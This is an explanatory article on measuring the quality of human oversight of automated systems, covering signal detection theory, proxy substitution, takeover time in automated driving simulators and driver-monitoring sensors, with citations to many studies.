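# Proxy measures of human oversight and the problem of proxy substitution

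## What oversight quality is and how a proxy replaces it

A driver in a partly automated car can rest a hand on the steering wheel and nudge it now and then while reading a phone. A sensor in the wheel registers the nudges, and the automated driving stays on as though the driver were watching the road.

The driver's job in such a car is a form of human oversight, in which a person monitors an automated system and can correct or stop it. Doctors do the same when they check a scan that software has already read, and so do programmers who review code from an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself). Oversight quality is the probability that the overseer notices a fault, judges it correctly, and acts effectively and in time, without intervening needlessly. That probability is hard to observe, so people usually record a proxy, which is a related quantity that is easier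 to measure. Examples include wheel movement, the seconds a driver takes to resume control, and the share of an AI system's proposals that a reviewer approves. Testing a proxy requires comparing it with a criterion measure, which is a more direct measure of oversight quality, such as how many faults the overseer catches or how much harm the overseer prevents. Proxy substitution occurs when people skip this comparison and treat the proxy as oversight quality itself.

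Criterion measures are imperfect too, and whether a measure counts as a criterion or a proxy depends on what it is compared with. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes ways to track how much of their own research AI companies delegate to AI agents. One of the proxies it lists is the share of deliberately flawed proposals that staff override. This share is a fairly direct measure compared with an approval rate, but it is still a stand-in for the paper's actual target, which is whether staff form their own judgement.

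The meaning of "oversight" is not settled. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed how regulators and management scholars use "oversight" and "control" and found that writers often use the two interchangeably. They propose using "control" for preventing failures beforehand or in real time, and "oversight" mostly for review after the event or at the level of policy. By that definition, a driver who grabs the wheel is exercising control. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight more broadly to include correcting a single output on the spot, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. The broader definition fits drivers, control-room staff and reviewers. The disagreement has a limited effect on measurement, since Manheim and Homewood also make the ability to detect failures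 the fundamental requirement, and a person's presence alone doesn't meet it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human to an automated decision does not by itself improve outcomes.

### Oversight as a chain

Suppose a fault has occurred. For the overseer to prevent the harm, four things have to go right in order, and each probability below assumes that the steps before it went well:

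P(success) = P(notice) × P(judge correctly, given noticed) × P(act in time, given judged) × P(action works, given timely)

When software misses a bleed on a head scan, the radiologist has to see the patch, recognise it as blood, and amend the report before another doctor relies on it, in a way that changes the treatment. Gaube and colleagues, building on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024), similarly separate monitoring, which depends on what the overseer knows and understands, from intervention, which depends on the overseer's actual power over the system.

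Because the terms multiply, one can improve while the overall result gets worse. In an invented example, an overseer notices 90% of faults, judges 80% of those correctly, acts in time on 90% of the ones judged correctly, and takes an action that works 95% of the time. The chance of success is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95, about 62%. Management then presses for speed. Timely action rises from 0.90 to 0.99, but people who hurry think less, and correct judgement falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The chance of success falls to 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.99 × 0.95, about 51%, although anyone tracking only speed would report an improvement.

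With the same numbers, faster responses could have improved success only a little. Had judgement stayed at 0.80, perfect timeliness would have raised success only to about 68%. The gain from raising timeliness from 0.90 to 0.99 disappears once correct judgement drops below roughly 0.73.

Nuclear engineers have a formal version of this trade-off. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *The NRC's New Human Reliability Analysis Method IDHEAS-ECA*, describe how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates the chance that a person fails at a safety task. The method breaks the task into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams, and it handles running out of time as a separate matter:

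P(failure) = 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>)

P<sub>c</sub> is the chance of an error in any of the five functions when there is enough time. P<sub>t</sub> is the chance that the task takes longer than the time available. The method includes time pressure in P<sub>c</sub>, because pressure makes people err, but not in P<sub>t</sub>. So an operator who rushes may lower P<sub>t</sub> while raising P<sub>c</sub>.

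*Human Reliability Analysis of See-and-Flee Actions* (Franklin, Grasso and Levine, 2022) applied the method to workers who must leave at once when they see or sense a release of hazardous material such as uranium hexafluoride. In its confined-space scenario, the worker has 60 seconds to escape, and P<sub>t</sub> is the estimated probability that escape takes longer than that. A timed drill could check P<sub>t</sub>, but it would reveal very little about whether a worker who had no warning would recognise the leak.

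*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the links with an experiment in which 36 programmers completed short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks the researchers planted a silent defect, an error that the supplied automatic checks would not catch. For instance, one billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

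The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with a silent defect. In 65 of them, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic check. In 40, they tested a risk raised by the task's requirements; in 35, the test produced evidence that exposed the defect; in 30, they understood the evidence; and in 26, they fixed the defect. Two more defects were fixed in other ways, for a total of 28 (39%).

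If exposing evidence counts as noticing, the main route gives 35/71 = 0.49 for noticing, 30/35 = 0.86 for judgement and 26/30 = 0.87 for an action that works. Timeliness hardly affects these results, since participants moved on when the checks had passed and they were satisfied. A stricter definition of noticing, which required more than evidence appearing on a screen, would lower the first figure and raise the second but leave their product unchanged. The estimates are also specific to these defects, because the share resolved ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Still, a log of whether people did any extra checking would have shown 92%, while only 39% of defects were fixed.

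Each of the common proxies attaches to the chain at some point and leaves the rest open.

| Proxy | Link it touches | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road | Notice, as a precondition | Whether the person sees the fault |
| Response time to an alarm | Notice (of the alarm) and the start of timely action | Whether the person understands the cause |
| Takeover time, from a car's request to the driver's first deliberate input | Act in time | Whether the manoeuvre is the right one and works |
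| Review time | Notice and judge, as an opportunity | How the reviewer spends the time |
| Approval rate or override rate | Judge, as a verdict | Whether the verdict is correct |
| Presence of a stop button or approval step | Act, as a means | Whether anyone uses it on the right occasion |

Some of these proxies cover less of their link than their names suggest. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) separates the time a person takes to acknowledge a handover from the time until that person is competently in control, and the person can help only once they are in control. An approval step can cover even less. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves an agent's high-level plan cannot catch an error in the detailed inputs of one of its actions. For that kind of error, P(notice) is zero, however conscientious the user.

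The proxies are still useful, because a bad value on a timing measure can rule out success. For example, a driver who takes over after the car has already hit something has failed, however good their judgement. Even when the timing is good, three other terms remain unknown.

### Telling faults from sound work

The chain covers only cases in which something is wrong, so an overseer who stopped every case would score very well on it. But most cases in most systems are fine, and stopping them all would make the system worthless. Gaube and colleagues say that the most demanding kind of oversight must also reduce the risks that human intervention introduces.

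Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, handles both sides. It starts with two rates. The hit rate is the share of real faults that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the overseer wrongly flags. The theory supposes that every case gives the overseer some impression of wrongness, stronger on average for faulty cases than for sound ones, with a good deal of overlap. Drawn as two bell curves along a line, the impressions from faulty cases sit to the right of those from sound cases. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is the overseer's sensitivity:

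d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Someone who flags half the faults and half the sound cases has a d′ of zero, which is no better than guessing.

The other quantity is the response threshold, which is how wrong something must look before the overseer objects. A common measure is c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], where a more negative value means the overseer rejects more readily. Moving the threshold raises or lowers both rates together without changing d′.

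Three hypothetical reviewers each see 1,000 cases, ten of them faulty. Ana flags 80% of the faulty cases and 20% of the sound ones, so her d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. Ben flags 93% of the faulty cases and 42% of the sound ones, so his d′ is 1.48 + 0.20 = 1.68. He catches about one more fault than Ana and raises about 218 more false alarms, but their equal d′ scores mean he is no better than she is at telling faulty cases from sound ones. Cara flags 21% of cases at random. Her override rate nearly matches Ana's, but she can expect to catch only two faults, while Ana catches eight.

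Whether Ana's threshold or Ben's is better depends on how much harm a missed fault does compared with a false alarm. If the faults kill people and each false alarm wastes a minute, Ben's is probably better. The theory does not settle which threshold to use, but it does distinguish Ben's suspicion from skill at detecting faults.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed this framework for people who oversee AI. They argue that detecting errors reliably is crucial to effective oversight, and they count unfair outputs as errors, as well as inaccurate ones. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect sensitivity, response bias (their term for where the threshold sits), or both. A reviewer who rejects more outputs after a training course may have become better at detecting errors or just more willing to reject, and the remedy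 is different in each case.

The proposal is hardest to apply to unfairness. Before anyone can count hits and false alarms, somebody has to decide which outputs were unfair, and Langer and colleagues accept that this means choosing a standard of fairness. Under a different standard, the same reviewer making the same decisions gets a different d′. Whether a reviewer missed a bleed or approved a wrong refund doesn't depend on such a choice, though it may take a while to find out.

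Separating d′ from the threshold also makes research questions more precise. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines what happens when a system shows a long display of its working to overseers that are language models. One hypothesis is that the overseers are gullible, so elaborate working makes errors harder for them to catch and d′ falls. The rival hypothesis is that more asserted steps invite more doubt, which shifts the threshold towards rejection but need not lower d′. An accuracy score alone could not distinguish between these hypotheses.

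The formula can fail on small samples. A reviewer who catches ten faults out of ten has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), in which people tried to tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a standard correction that adds half a hit to the count and one case to the total. Ten catches are weak evidence that a reviewer would catch every fault, and the correction lowers the rate to 10.5/11, or 0.95. The seeded-proposal measure in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* is only a hit rate, so it needs a false-alarm rate beside it, because staff who overrode everything would get a perfect score.

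### How substitution happens

Substitution in research means reporting the proxy as the quality. The data in *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) could easily have been reported this way. The study followed 14 drivers new to partial automation during a month with Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to watch the road throughout. When the steering-wheel sensor felt no input, the car displayed a reminder, then added sounds, and eventually locked the driver out of the system. By the fourth week, the rate of alerts that went past the first reminder had fallen by 64%, and drivers were answering the first reminder faster. A researcher who reported only these results could have claimed that the reminders taught people to pay attention.

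Mueller and colleagues also had video, which showed drivers spending more of the time around the alerts looking away from the road and doing other things. First reminders that did not escalate became 26% more frequent. Glances are also proxies, and a sample of 14 can't establish how many crashes any of this causes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the insurer-funded US body that ran the study with MIT, concedes in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that the effect on safety is hard to measure.

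Substitution in incentives means rewarding people for the proxy, as with the productivity targets Gaube and colleagues mention, which reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. The incentive can also be legal. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) sketches the checklist an auditor might derive from this requirement, with items such as whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer has heard about the human tendency to trust machines too much. A company could tick every item even if its overseer never catches a problem. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target, describes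 the usual result. This can happen without anyone mistaking the proxy for the goal, since a manager who rewards speed may know that it isn't the same as safety.

In substitution in thought, which management researchers call surrogation, people lose sight of the difference between the proxy and what it stands for. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, interpreted the Autopilot results this way, arguing that if a car trains drivers to think that attention means nudging the wheel, they will nudge the wheel. He may be right, but the study recorded what drivers did and provides little evidence of what they believed. Some may have known that they were satisfying the car's check without paying attention.

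The programming experiment gives more direct evidence of the belief. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants in advance that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality. One participant still said afterwards that when the tests and the check had both passed, the solution must be correct. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect went unresolved, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their results halfway through did not noticeably make their confidence match the outcome better, though it may have helped them check better, since the share of defects resolved rose from 28% to 51%.

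### Why people use proxies anyway

Proxies replace oversight quality partly because nobody can observe it directly. Mueller and colleagues write that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking, so a car has to infer engagement from the driver's hands or gaze. Wheel-sensor readings and timestamps are also very easy to log and provide a number for every trip.

Faults, by contrast, are rare. Suppose one case in 1,000 contains a serious fault and a reviewer handles 50 cases a day. To estimate the reviewer's hit rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 62 real faults if the true rate is near 80%. The reviewer sees one every 20 working days on average, so the estimate takes roughly five years, whereas the evaluator can measure average response time in a morning.

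Five years is optimistic, too, because it assumes that someone eventually discovers every fault the reviewer missed. Harm from a wrongly refused loan or an overlooked tumour may surface long afterwards, or never be traced to the decision. Manheim and Homewood note that even people reviewing events afterwards are far from perfect at finding whether and when a mistake occurred. The calculation omits undiscovered faults, so the hit rate looks better than it is.

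An organisation can get evidence sooner by deliberately testing overseers with known errors. Langer and colleagues, in their paper on compliance, favour this kind of evidence over checklists alone but acknowledge that it is expensive. Designing and interpreting the tests takes training in psychology or human-computer interaction, and results from one workplace may not carry over to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests, since a software update or a change of staff could make earlier results obsolete.

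## Takeover time in automated driving

Deliberate tests of overseers are hard to run in most workplaces but fairly easy in a driving simulator. Researchers can put the same crashed car in front of every participant, time the response and observe what follows. Most of this work concerns conditional automation (SAE Level 3), in which the car drives itself in set conditions and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. The usual measurement is takeover time, from the car's takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The same experiments often record mirror checks, accelerations and collisions too, so researchers can compare takeover time with the takeover quality that people use it as a proxy for.

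### From the request to the manoeuvre

A driver is playing a game on a tablet when the car sounds a tone and shows a red steering wheel on its display. The driver looks up at the road, puts the tablet down, takes the wheel and moves a foot to the pedals. At some point the driver deliberately steers or brakes. If avoiding the hazard requires a lane change, the driver also needs to check the side mirror and look over the shoulder. These steps overlap, and drivers often skip some of them.

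To time the deliberate input, researchers have to tell it apart from a hand settling on the wheel. Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *Take over!* (2013), counted steering once the wheel had turned more than 2 degrees and braking once the pedal had passed 10% of its travel:

takeover time = min(t<sub>steering > 2°</sub>, t<sub>brake > 10%</sub>) − t<sub>request</sub>

They reasoned that below those limits the driver is only steadying the car or barely slowing it. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) use the same end point in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles. They found that other researchers end the measurement when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button, and that the terms "takeover time", "reaction time" and "response time" are used inconsistently in the field.

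The choice of end point can double the measured takeover time. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath divided 60 people aged 20 to 76 into four groups, one of which played Tetris on a tablet while a simulated car drove along a motorway at 120 km/h. They reported how long it took for 90% of the Tetris players to complete each step of the takeover.

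| Step after the takeover request | 90% of drivers had done it by |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Automation off | 7–8 s |
| First look at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s |

The last two rows suggest that some of these people drove for several seconds before looking in a mirror. Takeover time does not include this delay if it is measured only until the automation switches off.

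The moment the hands reach the wheel is an especially poor endpoint for measuring takeover time, because drivers get there about equally fast whether or not they have understood the situation. In *What determines the take-over time?*, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015) sorted 89 drivers into low, medium and high risk by how they divided their gaze between the road and a visually demanding task. They then staged an emergency in which the vehicle ahead changed lanes 50 metres before a broken-down car while a convoy blocked the lane to the left. Drivers had between 4.9 and 6.6 seconds before hitting the broken-down car. The high-risk drivers reacted late and more often did the wrong thing, yet all three groups took about the same time to get physically ready to intervene. Zeeb and colleagues explain this with a model in which physical and mental preparation happen in parallel, so the hands can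 start moving as soon as the alarm sounds, while the driver is still working out what is on the road.

A year later, the same researchers had 79 participants resume control in four non-critical situations (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2016, *Is take-over time all that matters?*). Some had been writing an email, reading a news text or watching a video, while a control group had no other task. The tasks did not affect how soon drivers put their hands back on the wheel and had little if any effect on how soon they intervened. But drivers who had been reading or watching strayed on average 8–9 cm further from the centre of the lane. This small difference is not evidence of a higher crash risk, but it shows that two groups can have nearly the same response times and drive differently afterwards. Zeeb and colleagues concluded that drivers may get their hands and feet ready "almost reflexively", while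 distraction impairs their grasp of the situation.

Even a reflexive reach for the wheel takes longer when the driver has to put down a tablet first. Kuehn and colleagues thought that drivers could save part of the delay if they had no device to put down. Hands-on time therefore partly reflects what the driver was holding.

In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) tried to separate what affects the early steps of a takeover from what affects the later ones. They analysed 466 simulator takeovers by 57 drivers, each with seven seconds before a collision, under three levels of traffic and three levels of a memory task. For every takeover, they used questionnaires and eye movements to estimate the driver's situation awareness (how well the driver perceives and understands what is going on and can anticipate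 what comes next) and spare capacity (the driver's capability minus the demands of the task). They checked how much each estimate improved a statistical model that otherwise included only the driver's age, experience, style and similar traits.

Adding situation awareness to the model cut its typical error by about 9% in predicting when drivers pressed the takeover button and by about 10% in predicting when they looked back at the road. Adding spare capacity made no significant difference to either. For takeover time itself, spare capacity cut the error by about 12% and situation awareness by about 6%. Spare capacity also helped predict how sharply drivers steered, accelerated and braked, but situation awareness did not significantly improve those predictions. Neither helped predict how close the car came to a collision, measured in seconds.

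This fits the idea that the early steps and the manoeuvre depend on different things, but the evidence for spare capacity is a bit circular because drivers filled in the questionnaire after each takeover. A driver who has just braked hard may well rate the task as demanding for that reason. The predictions also show only association.

### Five seconds against seven

The experiment by Gold and colleagues remains the clearest demonstration that a quicker response can come with a worse takeover. It took place in a moving-base simulator at BMW, with 32 of the company's employees in the automated condition. The car drove itself at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway. The researchers told participants that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it signalled for help, and gave them a visual search task to keep their eyes off the road. After about 14 minutes,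 the takeover request sounded as the vehicle ahead swerved aside and revealed an accident. The middle lane was free, so drivers could either brake to a stop or steer round the accident.

Half the drivers had a time budget of five seconds before reaching the crashed cars, and half had seven. Gold and colleagues excluded four drivers because eye tracking showed that the accident scene had caught their attention in a way that changed their reactions. That left 15 drivers in the five-second group and 13 in the seven-second group.

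| | 5 s budget | 7 s budget |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to first deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Mean time to first deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Mean peak acceleration, automated driving | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Mean peak acceleration, manual driving | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

On takeover time alone, the five-second group did better by one second. But those drivers looked in their mirrors and over their shoulders less often, and they relied more on the brake. Three of them stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either group checked the blind spot, and Gold and colleagues point out that a vehicle there could have led to accidents in both groups.

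The paper's summary lists higher accelerations among the effects of a shorter time budget, but the difference between the two automated groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.419). The groups were small and accelerations varied widely within each, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Drivers who had been in manual control all along and encountered the same accident had less than half the peak acceleration of the automated group with a five-second budget, and less than a third with a seven-second budget. These differences were significant, although the manual groups included only five and eight drivers with usable data.

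Gold and colleagues varied the time budget and found that a shorter one made drivers both quicker and sloppier. Because this finding compares averages across budgets, it doesn't show whether quicker drivers were sloppier than slower drivers with the same budget.

Drivers used about one of the extra two seconds to think and the other to act. A driver who braked at the group's mean time had 2.94 seconds left with the short time budget and 3.90 seconds left with the long one.

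Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, suspected that much of the apparent harm from automation comes from the steps drivers must take before they can respond to a hazard. When the hazard appears, a manual driver is already holding the wheel and watching the road, while a driver using a tablet has to do both first, within the same few seconds. So they gave drivers time to prepare before the hazard came into view. On a test track, 33 Volvo employees rode in a car that seemed to drive itself, while a driver hidden in the back seat controlled it. The takeover request came 9 or 18 seconds before the car would reach a stationary balloon car. In both cases, the vehicle ahead hid the balloon car until about three seconds before impact. Another 15 participants drove with adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and distance.

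Nobody crashed. Drivers with the early and the late request took similar times to look up, drop their task, take the wheel and switch the automation off, but the early group started braking sooner, some of them before the obstacle was visible. Someone who had logged only how long drivers took to switch off the automation would have seen no benefit from the earlier request. In Gold's groups, takeover time had instead made the worse takeovers look better.

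### How long takeovers take

There is no single figure for how long a driver needs to take over. In a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, cited in a review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint, mean takeover times in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. The studies differed in their drivers, tasks, alarms and road situations, and the review identifies 23 influences on takeover time.

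Some of those influences have nothing to do with the driver's fitness as an overseer. In one experiment that the review tabulates, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. Talking on the phone in light traffic raised the average only to 2.76. Drivers in heavy traffic presumably have more to look at before they act, so they may be using the extra second well. Drivers also take longer when their time budget is larger. In another of the tabulated studies, they took 2.07 seconds when they had three seconds available, 2.98 when they had seven, and 3.47 when they had eleven. A longer takeover time may therefore show only that the car issued its request earlier.

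Road tests of prototypes give shorter times. The review cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the reviewers calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds. They take the gap between this mean and the meta-analysis as a warning that times from real cars and simulators can differ substantially. Differences in what the drivers were doing probably contribute to the gap too. Test drivers supervise a prototype as their job, while simulator participants are often absorbed in a task that the researchers chose to distract them. The 1.14-second mean is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a customer reading email would take over.

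Averages also mislead because they hide the slowest drivers. Takeover times are typically right-skewed, with most drivers clustered at the quick end and a long tail taking much longer. In an invented example where takeover times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, the mean is about 2.8 seconds, but one driver in 20 needs more than 5.7 seconds and one in 100 needs more than 8. With a seven-second budget, about 2% of drivers would reach the hazard before making any deliberate input, and others would have only a moment to spare.

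### The case for measuring it

None of this makes takeover time useless. It puts a floor under the time budget, because a driver who has not yet touched the controls cannot avoid anything. If M is the time the manoeuvre itself needs, a safe takeover requires:

takeover time + M ≤ time budget

Engineers need to know the takeover time to decide how far ahead a car's sensors must reach. Kuehn and colleagues, who used it for this purpose, looked at slow drivers as well as the average and concluded that the takeover period must exceed eight seconds for at least 90% of drivers to react correctly. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 267 metres in eight seconds.

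They also warned that takeover time alone does not adequately measure the quality of a takeover. Their results were not uniformly bad for distracted drivers. Collisions and critical situations were about as common among people who drove manually throughout, and the heavily distracted drivers went somewhat more slowly after taking over, which looks like sensible caution.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint propose that cars predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer for the manoeuvre and for errors in the prediction. From ten studies that recommended a time budget, they calculate a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a mean buffer of 6.00 seconds. Takeover time therefore covers less than a third of the recommended budget, and the buffer deserves at least as much attention. The buffer figure is a rough estimate, because in eight of the ten studies the recommended budget was at or above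 the longest one tested, so the average partly reflects the range of budgets the researchers chose to test.

The reviewers propose that the relation between time budget and outcome is an inverted U. Outcomes are poor when the budget is much shorter than the takeover time, improve as it lengthens, and decline slowly once it is longer than the driver needs. A very early request may seem like a false alarm to the driver. The reviewers sketched the curve from the literature without fitting it to data, and they describe experiments that would test it. Their "outcome" combines safety, comfort and efficiency. Past the peak, they expect safety to stay high while comfort and efficiency fall. That decline may not occur for all drivers, since one study in the review found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

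Regulators have still had to choose how long to give drivers to respond. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which are a form of conditional automation. Under the amended version that took effect in January 2023, if a driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must start a minimum-risk manoeuvre, typically slowing to a stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. It must keep driving in the meantime. The 10-second minimum does not apply if the system or the vehicle fails severely.

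Ten seconds is longer than most simulator studies allow, but it may still be too short for some people. The simulated car in the experiment by Kuehn and colleagues also stopped itself if the driver had not taken over within 10 seconds, and it sometimes had to. It took 12 to 15 seconds for 90% of the drivers who had been playing Tetris to look at both the mirror and the speedometer. A driver could therefore take over well within the UN limit without knowing what was behind the car. The 10 seconds also end when the car starts its own stopping manoeuvre, so the rule doesn't guarantee that every hazard is at least 10 seconds away.

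### When reaction time becomes the quality measure

Even researchers who distinguish takeover time from takeover quality sometimes use one to measure the other. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) describes them early on as separate aspects of performance, then reports two simulator studies. One, with 29 participants, compared warnings on the windscreen with warnings on a console display. This study "used the reaction time as a metric to evaluate the takeover quality", and the reaction was a thumb press on a red button.

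Their other study, with 37 participants, set the time budget at 4, 8 or 12 seconds and measured quality as the time remaining when the participant pressed the button. This is the budget minus the reaction time, so it is still a measure of speed. It also depends heavily on the budget the researchers chose. Someone who presses after three seconds scores 9 with the 12-second budget but 1 with the 4-second budget.

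The damage is limited because Gomaa and colleagues measured driving separately under another heading, so readers can see what the button press missed. They recorded lane position and steering, and in the display study they also compared each driver's path with an ideal one. Drivers in that study's more demanding environment, faster rural roads, pressed the button after 2.92 seconds, compared with 2.43 in the less demanding one. Although they pressed later, their paths matched the ideal more closely across all the takeovers. When the researchers compared just two similar crash scenes, one from each environment, drivers in the demanding one were again slower, but their paths matched the ideal less well.

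The average reaction time also excludes missed requests, because a driver who never presses the button has no reaction time. Excluding these worst responses improves the average. Participants missed 11 requests in the easier environment and 7 in the harder one. When Gomaa and colleagues counted each miss as seven seconds, the longest possible time, the difference in reaction time between the environments shrank to about 0.3 seconds and was no longer significant.

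### Judging the manoeuvre

A direct assessment of takeover quality has to examine how the driver handled the car. Liang, Calvert and van Lint extracted 38 indicators from the literature, including accelerations, lane position, collisions, heart rate and drivers' own ratings, and found no agreed standard among them. Studies that use different indicators can reach opposite conclusions.

Even mirror checks are hard to interpret. Gold and colleagues treat them as part of a safe lane change. But in the 466 takeovers that Liang, Kästle and colleagues analysed, drivers who spent longer looking at the side mirrors tended to take over later and to steer and brake more sharply. The researchers interpreted the longer looking as a sign that drivers had little spare capacity. Both interpretations could be right, for different drivers. Drivers' ratings of their own takeovers don't resolve this, because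 the most satisfied drivers tended to be confident risk-takers who had checked the mirrors only superficially.

Acceleration has a different problem, which is that some situations require it. At 120 km/h, a car travels 33 metres each second. In Gold's experiment, a driver who began braking at the five-second group's mean time had about 98 metres left. Stopping within a distance d from speed v takes a constant deceleration of v²/2d, or about 5.7 m/s² here. A driver who began braking at the seven-second group's mean time had 130 metres left and needed only 4.3 m/s². A driver who chose to stop therefore had to brake harder with the shorter time budget, however well they drove.

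In *Takeover Quality* (2020), Doubek, Loosveld and colleagues made this objection and proposed comparing the driver with a computed solution to the same situation. They used a trajectory planner, software that searches through possible manoeuvres and picks the one that scores best on progress, comfort and distance from other objects. In a simulator, 25 Porsche employees faced the same roadworks at 130 km/h, with 5, 7 or 20 seconds to respond and in light or medium traffic. In medium traffic, a faster car was coming up in the left-hand lane, which the driver needed to move into.

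The scenario with seven seconds and medium traffic exposed a flaw in the usual measures, which took no account of the overtaking car. The planner braked at about 4 m/s², let that car pass and then changed lanes. Some participants hardly braked and changed lanes at once, forcing the overtaking car into an emergency stop. They still did very well by the usual measures, because their deceleration was low and they stayed many seconds away from hitting the roadworks.

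Timing still mattered in this experiment. With five seconds and medium traffic, two participants hit the roadworks and three crossed the edge of the road, while nobody did either with seven or 20 seconds. A time measure would have indicated trouble in the five-second scenario, but only the planner showed which of the seven-second takeovers were dangerous.

The planner is a demanding standard, and not always the right one. It had full information about the situation from the moment of the request, whereas people needed about 0.9 seconds to look at the road and about two seconds to take the wheel. Its choice of path depends on how its designers weighted comfort against progress, and Doubek and colleagues do not claim that its paths are truly optimal. With 20 seconds available, it changed lanes later than most participants and ended up closer to the roadworks, and it would be odd to mark those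 drivers down for moving early. A large departure from the planner's path is a reason to examine the takeover, but a person still has to judge the reasons for it.

Gomaa and colleagues measured the correlation between the driver's path and the ideal one, which captures the shape of the path but ignores its scale. A driver who moved sideways at the right moments, but only half as far as necessary, could therefore get a perfect score and still hit the obstacle. Doubek avoids this problem by comparing each driver's deceleration, lane-change duration and safety margin with the planner's.

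These measures, timed or not, usually start from a takeover request, but some faults occur without one. In an experiment by TU Dresden and the vehicle-inspection company DEKRA, participants rode in a test car while reading or answering emails, as Level 3 permits. DEKRA's *Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving* describes a "silent error" in which the car drifted slowly towards the oncoming lane with no warning on the display. According to TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022), people were only partly able to take over quickly and safely when the technology malfunctioned. A silent error provides no request from which to measure takeover time. An evaluator could measure from the start of the drift instead, but the result would then include the time the driver took to notice the fault unaided, whereas in nearly every other takeover experiment an alarm alerts the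 driver.

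## Hands, eyes and button presses as evidence of attention

Partially automated cars often fail without warning. If the car's sensors miss a stopped vehicle ahead, nothing prompts the driver to act, and the driver's attention may be the only safeguard. Manufacturers therefore fit a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to infer whether the driver is attentive from a slight twist of the wheel, the direction of the eyes or a pressed button. Engineers decide how much of that signal counts as attention, and how long the car should wait without it before warning the driver.

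### What the sensors register

A torque sensor measures the twisting force on the steering wheel. In the version of Tesla's Autopilot described in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the weight of the driver's hands was enough to register. The check can also cause trouble for drivers who are trying to comply. One owner quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it hard to show the car that there were hands on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off. Another had sometimes forgotten "the nudging" during a phone call and lost the use of the system.

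Gaze monitoring uses a camera pointed at the driver's face and software that estimates where the head and eyes are pointing, then assigns the line of sight to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments or the central screen. In the Ford system examined in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), only gaze directed at the windscreen counts as attentive. The tracker's error can reach 4.1 degrees, which is about 2.6 inches at the lower edge of the windscreen and about 7 metres, or nearly two lanes, at a distance of 100 metres. The tracker's output is therefore evidence that a driver is facing the road, but it is too imprecise to establish that the driver is looking at a stopped car in the middle lane.

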